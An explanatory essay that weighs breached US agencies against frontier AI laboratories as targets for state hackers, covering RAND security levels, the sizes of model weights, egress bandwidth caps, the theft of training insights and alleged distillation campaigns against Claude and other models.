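# How Breached Government Agencies and Frontier AI Laboratories Differ as Targets for State Hackers

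## The argument from breached agencies to AI laboratories

An AI model's weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model behaves. They are stored in files, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, with or without its maker's restrictions. Frontier AI laboratories are the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They keep their best weights secret, partly to protect an expensive product and partly because someone could use a very capable model to do serious harm. They have most reason to fear theft by top-tier state attackers, meaning intelligence or military services with the resources to run the most capable cyber operations in the world. Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China's Nation-State Hacking Operations*, which cites Google research of September 2026, describes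 Chinese groups that target proprietary AI research and models.

State hackers have also breached several well-known American government agencies, and people who doubt that laboratories can protect their weights often cite those breaches. They reason that if the government cannot keep its own secrets, a decade-old company has little chance. The strength of this inference depends on how similar the two kinds of target are. A disanalogy is a difference between two cases that changes how far a conclusion about one applies to the other, and agencies and laboratories differ in many ways.

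### The premises

Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Top-tier states have breached agencies with large security resources.
2. AI laboratories are no better defended than those agencies in the ways that matter.
3. So a top-tier state that tries to take a laboratory's weights will get them.

The first premise is hard to dispute. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, lists bodies that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security, among them several US intelligence agencies, the Iranian nuclear programme, American nuclear power plants, Google and Microsoft. The list is weaker evidence about states than it appears. RAND's source for Microsoft concerns Lapsus$, a criminal extortion group, and its sources for the intelligence agencies are 2017 press reports about secrets that got out of the National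 Security Agency and the CIA. But if criminals can take source code from Microsoft, there is little reason to doubt that states can do at least as much.

The step to the conclusion is weaker, because a list of successes does not establish a success rate, and "will get them" requires a high one. Failed attempts seldom become public, and many national security experts interviewed by RAND said that the vast majority of attacks by highly resourced states do not either, so known breaches are not a random sample of attempts. A more careful conclusion, and the one worth examining, is that a state that tries has a good chance of succeeding.

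Differences between laboratories and agencies bear on the second premise, and they can weaken or strengthen the argument. A laboratory may be harder to break into than a government department if its computers are newer. But one that hires fast and has no access to government background checks may be easier to infiltrate, which strengthens the argument because the laboratory is then worse defended than an agency that was already breached. Pointing out a difference is therefore inconclusive without specifying whether it makes theft easier or harder, and at what stage.

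### The four steps of a theft

A theft of data over a network has four steps.

1. **Entry.** The attacker gets a foothold in the victim's systems. The way in may be a software flaw, a stolen credential (a password, key or token that lets its holder into a system), a supplier, or an insider, which means a person with legitimate access who steals, leaks or helps an outsider. All the points at which an attacker could try to enter make up the attack surface.
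2. **Staying hidden.** The attacker avoids discovery for as long as the operation lasts, which may be months. This step runs alongside the two that follow.
3. **Finding and collecting the asset.** The attacker works out where the valuable data is, gains the permissions needed to read it, and gathers it.
4. **Exfiltration.** The attacker moves the data out of the victim's systems. Security engineers call data that leaves a network egress, and the volume moved and the time this takes are the main trace the theft leaves, its exfiltration footprint.

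Each difference between agencies and laboratories affects one or more of these steps, and may not affect the others. Suppose every employee of a laboratory logs in with a physical security key. Stolen passwords are then much less useful to an outsider, so entry is harder. But the keys do not slow someone already inside with access to the weights from copying them out. A cap on outgoing data would slow the copying but would not make entry harder.

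Much of the published evidence is about single steps in an attack. RAND's experts rated how feasible 38 attack methods would be against an average technology company with only ordinary defences. They counted a method as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the model weights, even if stealing them would require other methods too. A high score for social engineering (tricking staff into giving access) is therefore evidence about entry, not the odds of losing the weights, which would take three more steps.

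A little arithmetic shows why the step matters. The chance that a theft succeeds is a product:

P(theft) = P(entry) × P(hidden, given entry) × P(collection, given both) × P(exfiltration, given all three)

In a hypothetical case where each attempt at entry has a one in five chance of success, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts gets in with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If better defences halve the chance of each attempt to one in ten, the attacker still gets in about 65% of the time. If an alarm during exfiltration ends the operation, however, the attacker gets only one try at that stage, and halving its chance of success halves the chance of the whole theft. Real attempts are not independent, since a clumsy one alerts the defenders, so these figures are only illustrative. They do suggest that a patient state can overcome better defences against entry more easily than equally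 improved defences against exfiltration.

The formula also leaves out an advantage for the attacker, who usually has more than one route through a step. RAND warned that strength against one class of attack does not make up for a gap against another. For example, a laboratory with excellent protection around its main store of weights can still lose them from a forgotten second copy.

### Three groups of breached agencies

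The breaches that people cite fall into three groups, and each supports a different inference about laboratories.

The first consists of neglected civilian systems. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's personnel department, disclosed that intruders had copied background-investigation records on about 21.5 million people. American officials linked the intruders to China. OPM is the most famous case but perhaps the least useful, because it barely supports the first premise. The government had enormous security resources, but OPM itself had few of them and ran legacy systems, meaning old hardware or software that is hard to patch, monitor or replace. The case implies only that a laboratory that neglected its systems as badly would probably lose its data too.

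In the second group, the attackers got in through suppliers, a method called supply-chain compromise. In the SolarWinds operation, discovered in 2020, Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in an update to widely used network-management software and used it to enter at least nine federal agencies. In 2023, a China-based group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge log-in tokens and read e-mail at the State and Commerce Departments. In December 2024, the Treasury Department reported that Chinese state hackers had used a key stolen from BeyondTrust, a supplier of remote-support software, to reach employees' workstations and unclassified documents.

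The supplier cases transfer better to laboratories. An agency could have run its own network well and still have let the attacker in because it trusted the supplier, and laboratories also depend on outside software, cloud providers and contractors. Bearman (2026), in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a post for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes a similar lapse at Anthropic. In April 2026 an unauthorised group used a third-party contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, a model then on limited release. Bearman does not report that the group copied the model's weights. Likewise, the supplier cases are good evidence that a state can get into a well-run organisation, but much weaker evidence that it can then steal something the size of a frontier model.

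The third group is intelligence agencies that lost data through insiders. Joshua Schulte, a CIA software engineer, leaked the agency's hacking tools to WikiLeaks, which published them in 2017 under the name Vault 7. A jury convicted him in 2022. The CIA had classified networks, cleared staff and a professional interest in secrecy, so nobody can blame the loss on neglect. An insider like Schulte already has access and knows where the valuable files are. This group is the most worrying of the three for laboratories, because it is hard to see why a company would be better than the CIA at spotting one disloyal employee. But the loss did not require a foreign service to hack the CIA, so it is weak evidence about the skill of state hackers.

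### RAND's attacker categories and security levels

The phrases "a state that tries" and "well defended" both cover a wide range. RAND's 2024 report introduced a scale for each, after interviews with more than thirty experts from government, the security industry and the laboratories. It sorts attacks into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and existing infrastructure behind a single operation. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the category of attack that a system at each level should withstand.

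| Security level | Should withstand | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | OC2: professional, opportunistic attackers | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but real access |
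| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people of varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, with state infrastructure |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

The last two rows both describe states, but OC5 operations have ten times the people and a hundred times the money of OC4 operations. According to RAND, the top cyber nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. The difference is largely attacker priority, meaning the share of its best people, tools and patience that a state gives to one target. The budgets also understate a state's resources, because it already has tools and access from earlier operations. Any placement of the agency breaches on this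 scale is a guess, but most were probably OC4, because OC4 operations are much more common, with SolarWinds the most likely exception. If that is right, the breaches show what a state can do on an ordinary budget, and a laboratory that became a top priority would face worse attacks.

A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its category of attack (most such attacks, at SL2 and SL4), whereas one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the operations in its category. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. It also judged that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. That judgement comes close to the conclusion of the argument from breached agencies, but it rests mainly on expert judgement about methods of attack, so it would still hold even if every agency case were a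 poor comparison.

Some experts, though, thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation. Because they disagreed so widely, the upper half of the scale is better read as informed proposals than as a measurement.

The levels apply to systems, so one organisation can have systems at several levels. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's scale to algorithmic insights, the knowledge of how to build and train a model that exists in code, documents and people's heads. They note that a laboratory might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. Agencies also protect some systems more than others. RAND's SL5 benchmark includes protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most sensitive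 compartmented secrets. OPM's personnel files and the e-mail that Storm-0558 read were on unclassified systems, so their loss is weak evidence about how well SL5 would withstand an attack. Vault 7 is more relevant because it was taken from a classified network.

RAND said that its benchmarks were lists of measures, not a complete standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to set one for the top level. The draft, version 0.1 of March 2026, adds to the 2024 scale in three ways. First, it turns the goal into specific requirements, written as additions to the US government's standard catalogue of security controls, and starts with those that take years to put in place. Second, it extends protection beyond the weights to a laboratory's research and software, the data that goes into its models, and their outputs, which a rival could use to train a model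 that copies some of their abilities (distillation). Third, it sketches a network with no outside connections that contains "Weight Enclaves", each in a single building, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Data too large to send at that speed has to travel on encrypted storage devices.

Of the four steps, the isolated network makes entry harder, and the bandwidth limit should stop exfiltration even if every other measure has failed. The draft's acknowledgements include the chief information security officer of OpenAI and a deputy one at Anthropic, with a note that a listing does not imply endorsement. The draft leaves some large questions open, such as whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. RAND has also published a design for one part of the problem in *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, which describes purpose-built SL5 sites for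 running models after training. These documents are plans and do not show that any laboratory has reached SL5.

### Estimates of where laboratories stand

Public estimates put the laboratories well below that. In a May 2025 conference talk (*Security*), Thiergart gave her own estimate that most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might be starting on SL4, and that some were much lower. She said that nobody states the levels publicly. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an online essay, gives a guess of slightly above SL2 for OpenAI and reports Google DeepMind's own statement that it had implemented SL2. By May 2026 Bearman considered frontier companies "broadly equivalent" to SL3, but he did not explain how he reached that rating.

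These are informed opinions that an outsider cannot check, but they fit one company's stated security aims. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the standard Anthropic had set for models at its third risk tier, ASL-3. The standard covered criminals, corporate spies and employees, but it covered state programmes only where they used broad, untargeted techniques. It did not cover a state that built a new attack specifically for Anthropic.

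If the laboratories are at SL3, the argument barely needs the evidence from breached agencies. A system at that level should stop criminals and insiders, but the definition includes no assurance against even a standard state operation, and the top nations can run more than a hundred of those a year. Such an operation could still fail, because an overall rating averages over the four steps. Bearman points out that Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 describes two controls closer to SL4. One is a list of approved programs, with everything else blocked from running. The other is an egress bandwidth limit, which caps how fast data may leave the environment that holds the weights. Anthropic enforces the cap in its network, whereas RAND's SL4 requires hardware, so the cap only partly meets that standard. But it does restrict exfiltration, so a laboratory rated SL3 overall could be considerably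 harder to steal from at that step than its rating suggests.

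## What must be stolen: weights compared with records, documents and credentials

A cap on outgoing data is useful only against a thief who has to move a lot of it, such as someone stealing a frontier model's weights rather than a password. The agency breaches were mostly thefts of personnel records, e-mail, internal documents and credentials, which differ from weights in other ways besides size.

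| | Model weights | Records and documents | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.5 to 2 TB for a model with 1 trillion parameters | Kilobytes for one file, up to terabytes for a large archive | A few kilobytes at most |
| Value of a part | Little, unless the part is nearly the whole | Each file has some value of its own | None, but the whole is tiny |
| Copies and places | Complete copies on servers for training, research and customer use | Databases, mailboxes, laptops, backups, paper | Staff devices, servers, program code, suppliers' systems |
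| Unencrypted while in use? | Yes, all of it, for as long as the model runs | Only the files that someone has open | Passwords yes; some keys never leave a protected chip |
| How long it keeps its value | Months to a few years | Days to decades | Until it expires or its owner cancels it |
| What the thief needs to use it | Many AI processors and the model's architecture | Someone to read it | A system that still accepts it |

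### Size

Engineers call the individual numbers in a weights file parameters. The size of the file follows directly:

size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

The laboratory chooses how precisely to store each number. A model with 1 trillion parameters takes up:

- 2 TB at 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter
- 1 TB at 8 bits (1 byte)
- 0.5 TB at 4 bits (half a byte)

Lower precision reduces quality somewhat, but companies often run models at 8 or 4 bits because it is cheaper. A thief needs only the smallest copy that still works well. If a laboratory serves its customers from a 4-bit version, that copy is a quarter the size of the 16-bit original. Files saved during training can be several times larger because they include extra data for resuming an interrupted run, but a thief who only wants to run the model does not need that data.

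Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that publishes its weights, says its January 2026 model, Kimi K2.5, has 1 trillion parameters. The company distributes the model mostly at 4 bits per parameter. The download is about 0.6 TB, slightly more than the formula gives, because some parts are stored at higher precision. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their closed models. RAND estimated in 2024 that frontier models were terabytes in size, but its source for GPT-4's size was a podcast interview with someone outside OpenAI. The range in the table is therefore a reasonable guess for closed models, and it could be several times too high or too low.

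Attackers take data from at least some victims in quantities comparable to a weights file. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal extortion group, who took more than a terabyte from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. The same report covers a Russian espionage operation that extracted and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Anthropic considers that operation consistent with Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the group behind the SolarWinds breach. The size of a weights file is an obstacle mainly because the thief needs nearly all of it.

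### What an interrupted thief keeps

A thief who loses access halfway through copying records still has half of them. Each background investigation is useful on its own, and a single mailbox may contain the message the attacker wanted.

Weights are different because of how a model computes. It passes its input through a long series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. If a third of the layers are missing, the rest receive numbers they were not trained to handle. Many large models are also divided into "experts", groups of parameters, only a few of which are active at a time. Kimi K2.5 uses about 32 billion of its parameters, or 3%, for each token (a word or piece of a word). But the selection changes from token to token, so a thief would need more than the 3% used for any one token.

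Suppose defenders have a probability *q* of cutting off a transfer before it finishes, and are equally likely to do so at any point. A records thief then keeps on average 1 − *q*/2 of the files, while a weights thief gets the complete model with probability 1 − *q*.

| Chance of interruption | Average share of records kept | Chance of a complete model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 80% | 60% | 20% |
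| 95% | 52.5% | 5% |

If defenders raise their chance of interrupting a theft from 80% to 95%, a records thief's expected haul falls by an eighth, while a weights thief's chance of success falls by three quarters. Better monitoring of outgoing data therefore helps a laboratory guarding weights more than an agency guarding files.

This comparison is too simple for both weights and records. Researchers who shrink models have found that a network can lose some of its layers and recover much of its ability after a little further training, so a thief needs less than 100% of the weights for a useful copy. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much less for a frontier model. A thief can also steal the weights in stages, as long as all the pieces come from the same version of the model. The value of records does not rise evenly with their number. A spy service may want one official's file and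 have no interest in the other 21 million, but some uses of the OPM records, such as checking whether a supposed diplomat has an ordinary personnel history, need a nearly complete set. "All or nothing" is still a fair description of weights compared with records, but it gives no protection once the whole file has been stolen.

### Copies and encryption

Agencies spread their secrets widely because staff have to read them. An official deciding on a security clearance needs to see the file, and an e-mail exists in the mailbox of everyone who received it. Weights are easier to track. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the 2024 analysis of weights covered five environments: training, research, internal use, public access over the internet, and installation on customers' premises. In each, the weights are files in a known location. Even at SL2, RAND's benchmark allows weights only on servers,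 never on laptops.

Most people who use a model send it text and get text back, so they don't need to read its weights. RAND saw this as a reason to think weights are easier to protect than other parts of an AI system, since a laboratory can build interfaces that let staff run a model without being able to copy it. An agency can build similar interfaces for some database queries, but not for memos, which staff must read to use. The protection is incomplete because some engineers still need direct access to the weights. A model in heavy demand also runs on many groups of servers, each with a complete copy, and the laboratory cannot disconnect them from the internet without cutting off its customers.

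Encryption, however, protects records better than weights. Encrypting a stored file protects it from someone who takes it without the key. But no practical method lets a processor run a large model at useful speed on encrypted numbers, so the machines that serve a model continuously hold all of its weights decrypted. A well-designed records system decrypts only one file at a time, for one reader. Some newer AI processors keep data encrypted until it reaches the chip, which reduces the exposure of the weights but doesn't eliminate it.

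A small stolen credential can give intruders extensive access. The signing key that Storm-0558 stole was a few lines of text. Anthropic found that the intruders in one of the ShinyHunters cases went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud environment in about three hours. A credential can help intruders get in and reach the weights, but they must still steal the weights themselves. A laboratory that loses a credential has therefore lost a layer of defence but may still have time to stop the theft.

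### How long the asset keeps its value

A background investigation file lists a person's relatives, past addresses, foreign contacts, debts and sometimes fingerprints. Most of these are hard or impossible to change. Someone who was 25 when hackers stole their file from OPM in 2015 could be running an embassy in 2045, and the file would still help a foreign intelligence service decide how to approach them.

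A model ages much faster. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If a stolen model is valued by the computing power that a rival would otherwise need to match it, the share of its value left after *t* months is:

V(t) = 2^(−t/8)

This gives about 35% after one year and 12.5% after two. The estimate leaves out growth in the computing power companies use for training, which the same authors put at about fivefold a year and which pushes an old model further behind the best available. Anthropic's releases also suggest that models are superseded quickly. Its report on misuse between December 2025 and August 2026 mentions distillation campaigns against three successive versions of its Opus model, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8.

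Delaying a theft therefore helps a laboratory more than an agency. If better security postpones the theft by a year, the thief gets a model that has lost about two thirds of its value under this formula. The same delay would have done OPM almost no good. But the formula measures only competitive value. A model that can help someone build a weapon can do so just as well after its maker releases a better one. And an attacker with a hidden foothold can wait for the next model, so a laboratory has to keep protecting new weights as it produces them.

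Stolen weights are in principle harder to exploit than personnel files, which a thief only has to read, but this difference matters less for states than for criminals. According to RAND, running stolen weights requires computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture, the structure it has before training begins. A thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights. A large state has its own data centres, and running a model takes far less computing power than training one.

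### Knowledge of how to train a model

So far the comparison favours laboratories on most counts, but it assumes that the state wants the weights. The state might prefer to learn how to build such models itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied the theft of algorithmic insights, such as new architectures, training methods, ways of preparing data, and techniques for running models efficiently. They drew on a workshop in May 2025 and later discussions with 20 experts, so their ratings of attacks are informed judgements rather than measurements.

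The team's main point is that insights "resist centralization" because so many machines, messages and people hold them. Researchers have to know what they are working on, so a laboratory cannot keep insights from them the way it can ban weights from their laptops. The team recommends dividing insights into compartments and keeping them in fewer places, but thinks complete isolation may be infeasible.

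Insights can also leak through channels that carry very little data, such as a short conversation, a glimpse of a screen or a few lines of notes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Workshop participants thought an idea like this could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Insights have no "size defense", as the team puts it, and their strategic value is not strongly related to how easy they are to protect.

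Some insights are much bigger than that. A complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, too much to pass on in conversation. But 50,000 lines at 50 characters each come to only 2.5 MB, roughly a millionth of a 2 TB weights file. A limit on outgoing data strict enough to stop a theft of that size would also stop engineers from sending ordinary e-mail attachments.

When the target is an insight, two of the four steps, collection and exfiltration, can merge. Listening in on a meeting may be the entire theft, whereas it would be only a small part of an operation to steal weights. The team identified 44 methods of attack, six of them specific to insights. The experts were most worried about human sources, and they judged some methods, including social engineering and the use of exposed credentials, feasible even for amateurs, mainly because these exploit the defender's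 mistakes.

Whether insights are worth as much as weights depends on who steals them. Weights give the thief a working model immediately, while an insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights more valuable than any single model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. A company that had obtained this method before publication could have made each of its later models more useful. To benefit from an insight, the thief needs computing power, data and skilled engineers. Some insights also stay valuable for only a few weeks before others discover them independently or something better replaces them. A state with a strong AI industry can supply the necessary computing power, data and engineers, and for such a state I see no good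 reason to rank insights below weights.

Laboratories also hold ordinary records, including confidential material that customers paste into conversations with a model. Anthropic found working credentials for a Russian government database, and surveillance footage submitted for analysis by a user probably linked to the Chinese military. The users thought they were using Chinese models, but the makers of those models had secretly forwarded their requests to Claude. A stored archive of such conversations has the same weakness as an agency's mail server, because any part of it could be useful to a spy.

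### Distillation

A rival can also acquire some of a model's abilities without breaking into anything, by collecting the model's answers to large numbers of questions. This method, called distillation, is legal and common when the model's owner agrees. American companies forbid customers to use it to build competing models, and they accuse several Chinese companies of doing so through fraudulent accounts.

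The American government made the accusation formally on 8 September 2026, in a joint advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. It describes distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy rather than a supplement to it. It also says the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying that the government directed them.

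The advisory's dates for DeepSeek's distillation cannot be right as printed. NSA, CISA and FBI list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after that period and months after R1 came out. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind. The error does not refute the general charge, but it is a reason for caution about the details.

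Anthropic has published the most specific numbers. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba, peaking at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. It alleges that Alibaba used the answers to improve its Qwen models, and it attributes another 23 million exchanges in the same months to Moonshot. In an earlier letter to two American senators, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges by the Alibaba operators between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* (2026). The two periods overlap, so adding the totals could count some exchanges twice. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came after 5 June.

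China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation baseless in a statement of 9 September, describing distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use (translated in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation*, 2026). It accused Washington of double standards, saying that American companies extensively distil Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, according to its story in Broadband Breakfast, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Alibaba had also not answered the *Global Times*, a Chinese state-run newspaper, about the June letter. In the newspaper's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, formerly of the AI company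 SenseTime, said the allegations reflected anxiety about losing technological dominance. Anthropic has since accused SenseTime of distillation too.

Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's logs, and the company has a commercial interest in the matter. It has asked Congress to penalise the Chinese laboratories. I trust the number of exchanges more than the attribution to particular companies, because counting requests is easier than proving who sent them through layers of resellers. But even if the attribution were wrong and the true figure were a tenth of Anthropic's, someone would still have collected 15 million answers from Claude without stealing its weights.

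If the average answer was 1,000 tokens long, or about 4 KB of text, 151 million answers would total 0.6 TB, as much as the published weights of Kimi K2.5. All of it left through the channel that Anthropic uses to serve its customers. A limit on the bandwidth of the environment that holds the weights has to leave room for the answers that customers pay for.

Distillation gives a rival less than the weights would, because the resulting model imitates only some of the original's abilities, and only those the owner has put on sale. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are not available to the general public. It also reports that Z.AI gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's public Fable model because the safeguards spoiled the results. Someone with the weights could remove those safeguards. But an imitation obtained through some fake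 accounts may be good enough to make a state want the weights less if it mainly wants its own companies to catch up.

The laboratory's advantage over the breached agencies therefore applies only to the weights. A state that wants Mythos 5 itself, free of its restrictions, has to copy almost all of a very large file out of Anthropic's systems before someone notices. Learning how Anthropic trained the model, or what its customers have been typing, would take the kind of espionage that states have already carried out successfully against the State Department and the CIA.

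## How visible the theft of weights is on the network

Defenders can discover a break-in through an odd login, an unfamiliar program on a server or a warning from another company. They have one more chance to detect the theft of weights, because a very large amount of data has to leave their systems. With ordinary network security techniques, they can measure outgoing data without knowing what it contains and limit how fast it leaves.

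### Baselines, alarms and caps

Egress monitoring begins with a baseline of normal traffic. Software on the servers, or on the network equipment at the edge of a data centre, counts outgoing bytes and records the count every few seconds. After some weeks, the security team knows roughly how much data leaves at each hour of the day, which machines send it and where it goes.

For *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) built a small system of this kind on two servers with two AI processors each. They wanted to show how a company could prove to outsiders that it was not training a new model, so they measured traffic between the servers rather than traffic leaving the data centre, but the method is much the same. Traffic averaged about 10 KB a second while the servers answered users' requests and about 1 GB a second, or 100,000 times as much, while they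 trained a model.

A gap that wide makes it easy to choose the level of traffic that sets off an alarm, but traffic on real networks is less regular. If the threshold is just above the baseline, every busy hour produces a false alarm, and staff start to ignore them. If it is much higher, a slow theft can stay below it. Even in this small test, harmless image generation peaked at about 700 KB a second, close to the proposed limit of 1 MB.

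An alarm is also useless if nobody reacts in time. A cap keeps the transfer slow even if the alarm fails or nobody is watching, because the network equipment sends nothing faster than the set rate. The two work best together. A fast transfer sets off the alarm, and a transfer slow enough to avoid it takes so long that the defenders may find the intruder in some other way.

### How much time a cap buys

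Engineers measure network speed in bits per second and files in bytes of eight bits each, so:

transfer time = size in bytes × 8 ÷ speed in bits per second

A 2 TB file, the size of a model with 1 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, contains 16 trillion bits.

| Speed limit | 2 TB file | 0.2 TB file | 4 KB signing key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes | 0.03 milliseconds |
| 100 Mbit/s | 44 hours | 4.4 hours | 0.3 milliseconds |
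| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 44 hours | 3 milliseconds |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 18.5 days | 0.03 seconds |

These times assume that the thief can use all of the permitted speed. The 0.2 TB column covers a thief who would accept a much smaller version of the model. RAND therefore advises laboratories to set their limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than the stored file. At a tenth of the size, the theft would take less than two days under a cap of 10 Mbit/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran into a similar problem with training, where total traffic fell from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB when they used a method that makes the servers exchange results less often. Any such limit depends on a guess about the least data the forbidden activity needs.

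A signing key like the one Storm-0558 stole can be sent out in a fraction of a second at every speed in the table. An ordinary web page is hundreds of times larger, so an alarm based on traffic volume could not detect the key, and a cap strict enough to delay it would also stop all other traffic. Egress limits therefore do not protect the keys that laboratories hold either.

The value of the extra time depends on how likely the defenders are to find the intruder by other means. Suppose they have the same chance *p* of doing so on each day of the transfer. The chance that a theft lasting *d* days finishes first is then (1 − *p*)^*d*. For a 2 TB file this gives:

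| Speed limit | *p* = 0.1% a day | *p* = 1% a day | *p* = 5% a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | over 99% | over 99% | 99% |
| 100 Mbit/s | over 99% | 98% | 91% |
| 10 Mbit/s | 98% | 83% | 39% |
| 1 Mbit/s | 83% | 16% | under 0.01% |

The daily chances are invented, and real ones would change during an operation, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact values. The strictest cap in the table stops only about one theft in six with poor monitoring, but nearly all of them with good monitoring. Even with good monitoring, a cap of 1 Gbit/s makes hardly any difference.

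A slow transfer reduces the value of a stolen model to the thief, even if nobody detects the theft. If a model's competitive value halves every eight months, as in the estimate used earlier, the model loses about two fifths of that value during a 185-day transfer.

### Anthropic's cap and stricter proposals

Anthropic announced its cap on egress bandwidth in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls its egress bandwidth controls "preliminary". They were among more than 100 new security measures, and Anthropic considered them more experimental than the others it highlighted, many of which follow established practice.

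Anthropic reasoned that the size of the weights helps the defender once outgoing traffic is limited. Unusual bandwidth use can reveal a theft, and security systems can then block the traffic. The company expected that "over time" the limits would become low enough to make it very difficult to take the weights before being detected, "even if an attacker has otherwise significantly compromised our systems". This implies that the limits were not yet that low in May 2025. Neither the announcement nor the longer report gives a speed, so outsiders cannot work out how many hours or days the cap would delay a theft.

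Anthropic got some benefit from limiting outgoing data even before the limits were tight. It first had to find out how data was leaving its internal systems, and it credits this work with improving its ability to detect and respond to attacks. It also described the limits as preparation for keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, if that ever becomes necessary.

Little has been published about Anthropic's cap on outgoing data since the May 2025 report. Bearman's account of the company's February 2026 risk report suggests that the cap was still in place. In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin still cited the May 2025 report as their example of such limits in use. So the evidence that a frontier laboratory caps its outgoing data comes mainly from that laboratory's own statements.

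RAND had recommended caps in 2024, as one of three acceptable ways for staff to work with weights at SL3. Under this option researchers may run any program they like on a server that holds the weights, but its total output has to stay very small, for example below 1% of the size of the weights per year. RAND's example is a server that sends out at most 400 KB an hour. This comes to 3.5 GB a year, so a 2 TB file would take about 570 years. (RAND describes the limit as about 100 bits per second. It is actually about 100 bytes per second, or 900 bits, but the slip does not affect the conclusion.)

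A second RAND example sets much looser limits. Each approved researcher gets 1 GB of output a month, and the laboratory allows perhaps 50 accounts. A single disloyal researcher could take 12 GB a year, about 1% of a 1 TB model. But a state that controlled all 50 accounts could take 600 GB a year. That is more than half of the model, and if the model has 1 trillion parameters, it is more than a complete 4-bit copy. To protect against a state, a laboratory therefore needs a low limit on total output as well as individual quotas.

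RAND requires a hardware limit at SL4 because it no longer trusts software to hold against attackers at that level. The SL4 benchmark also includes automated and manual attempts by the laboratory to steal its own weights. Such a test would be better evidence that the limit works than a description of its design.

The draft SL5 standard goes furthest. Thiergart and colleagues intend its physical cap to make the transfer so slow that *p* in the table above hardly matters. They leave each laboratory to choose the speed based on the size of its model and the threats it expects.

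Their approach works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. They say that a laboratory needs other controls if it isn't. To save bandwidth, they suggest keeping data-heavy systems inside the protected area, sending out only summaries of results, and stripping out the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

However, the draft avoids the hardest case because its network has no systems that the public can reach. It is meant mainly for a laboratory that is close to automating its own AI research and whose best models are worth more used inside the company than sold to customers.

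### Terabytes that agencies lost

Size alone does not protect data, since American agencies and their contractors have lost so much of it. Three cases come up often, and the quality of their figures varies widely.

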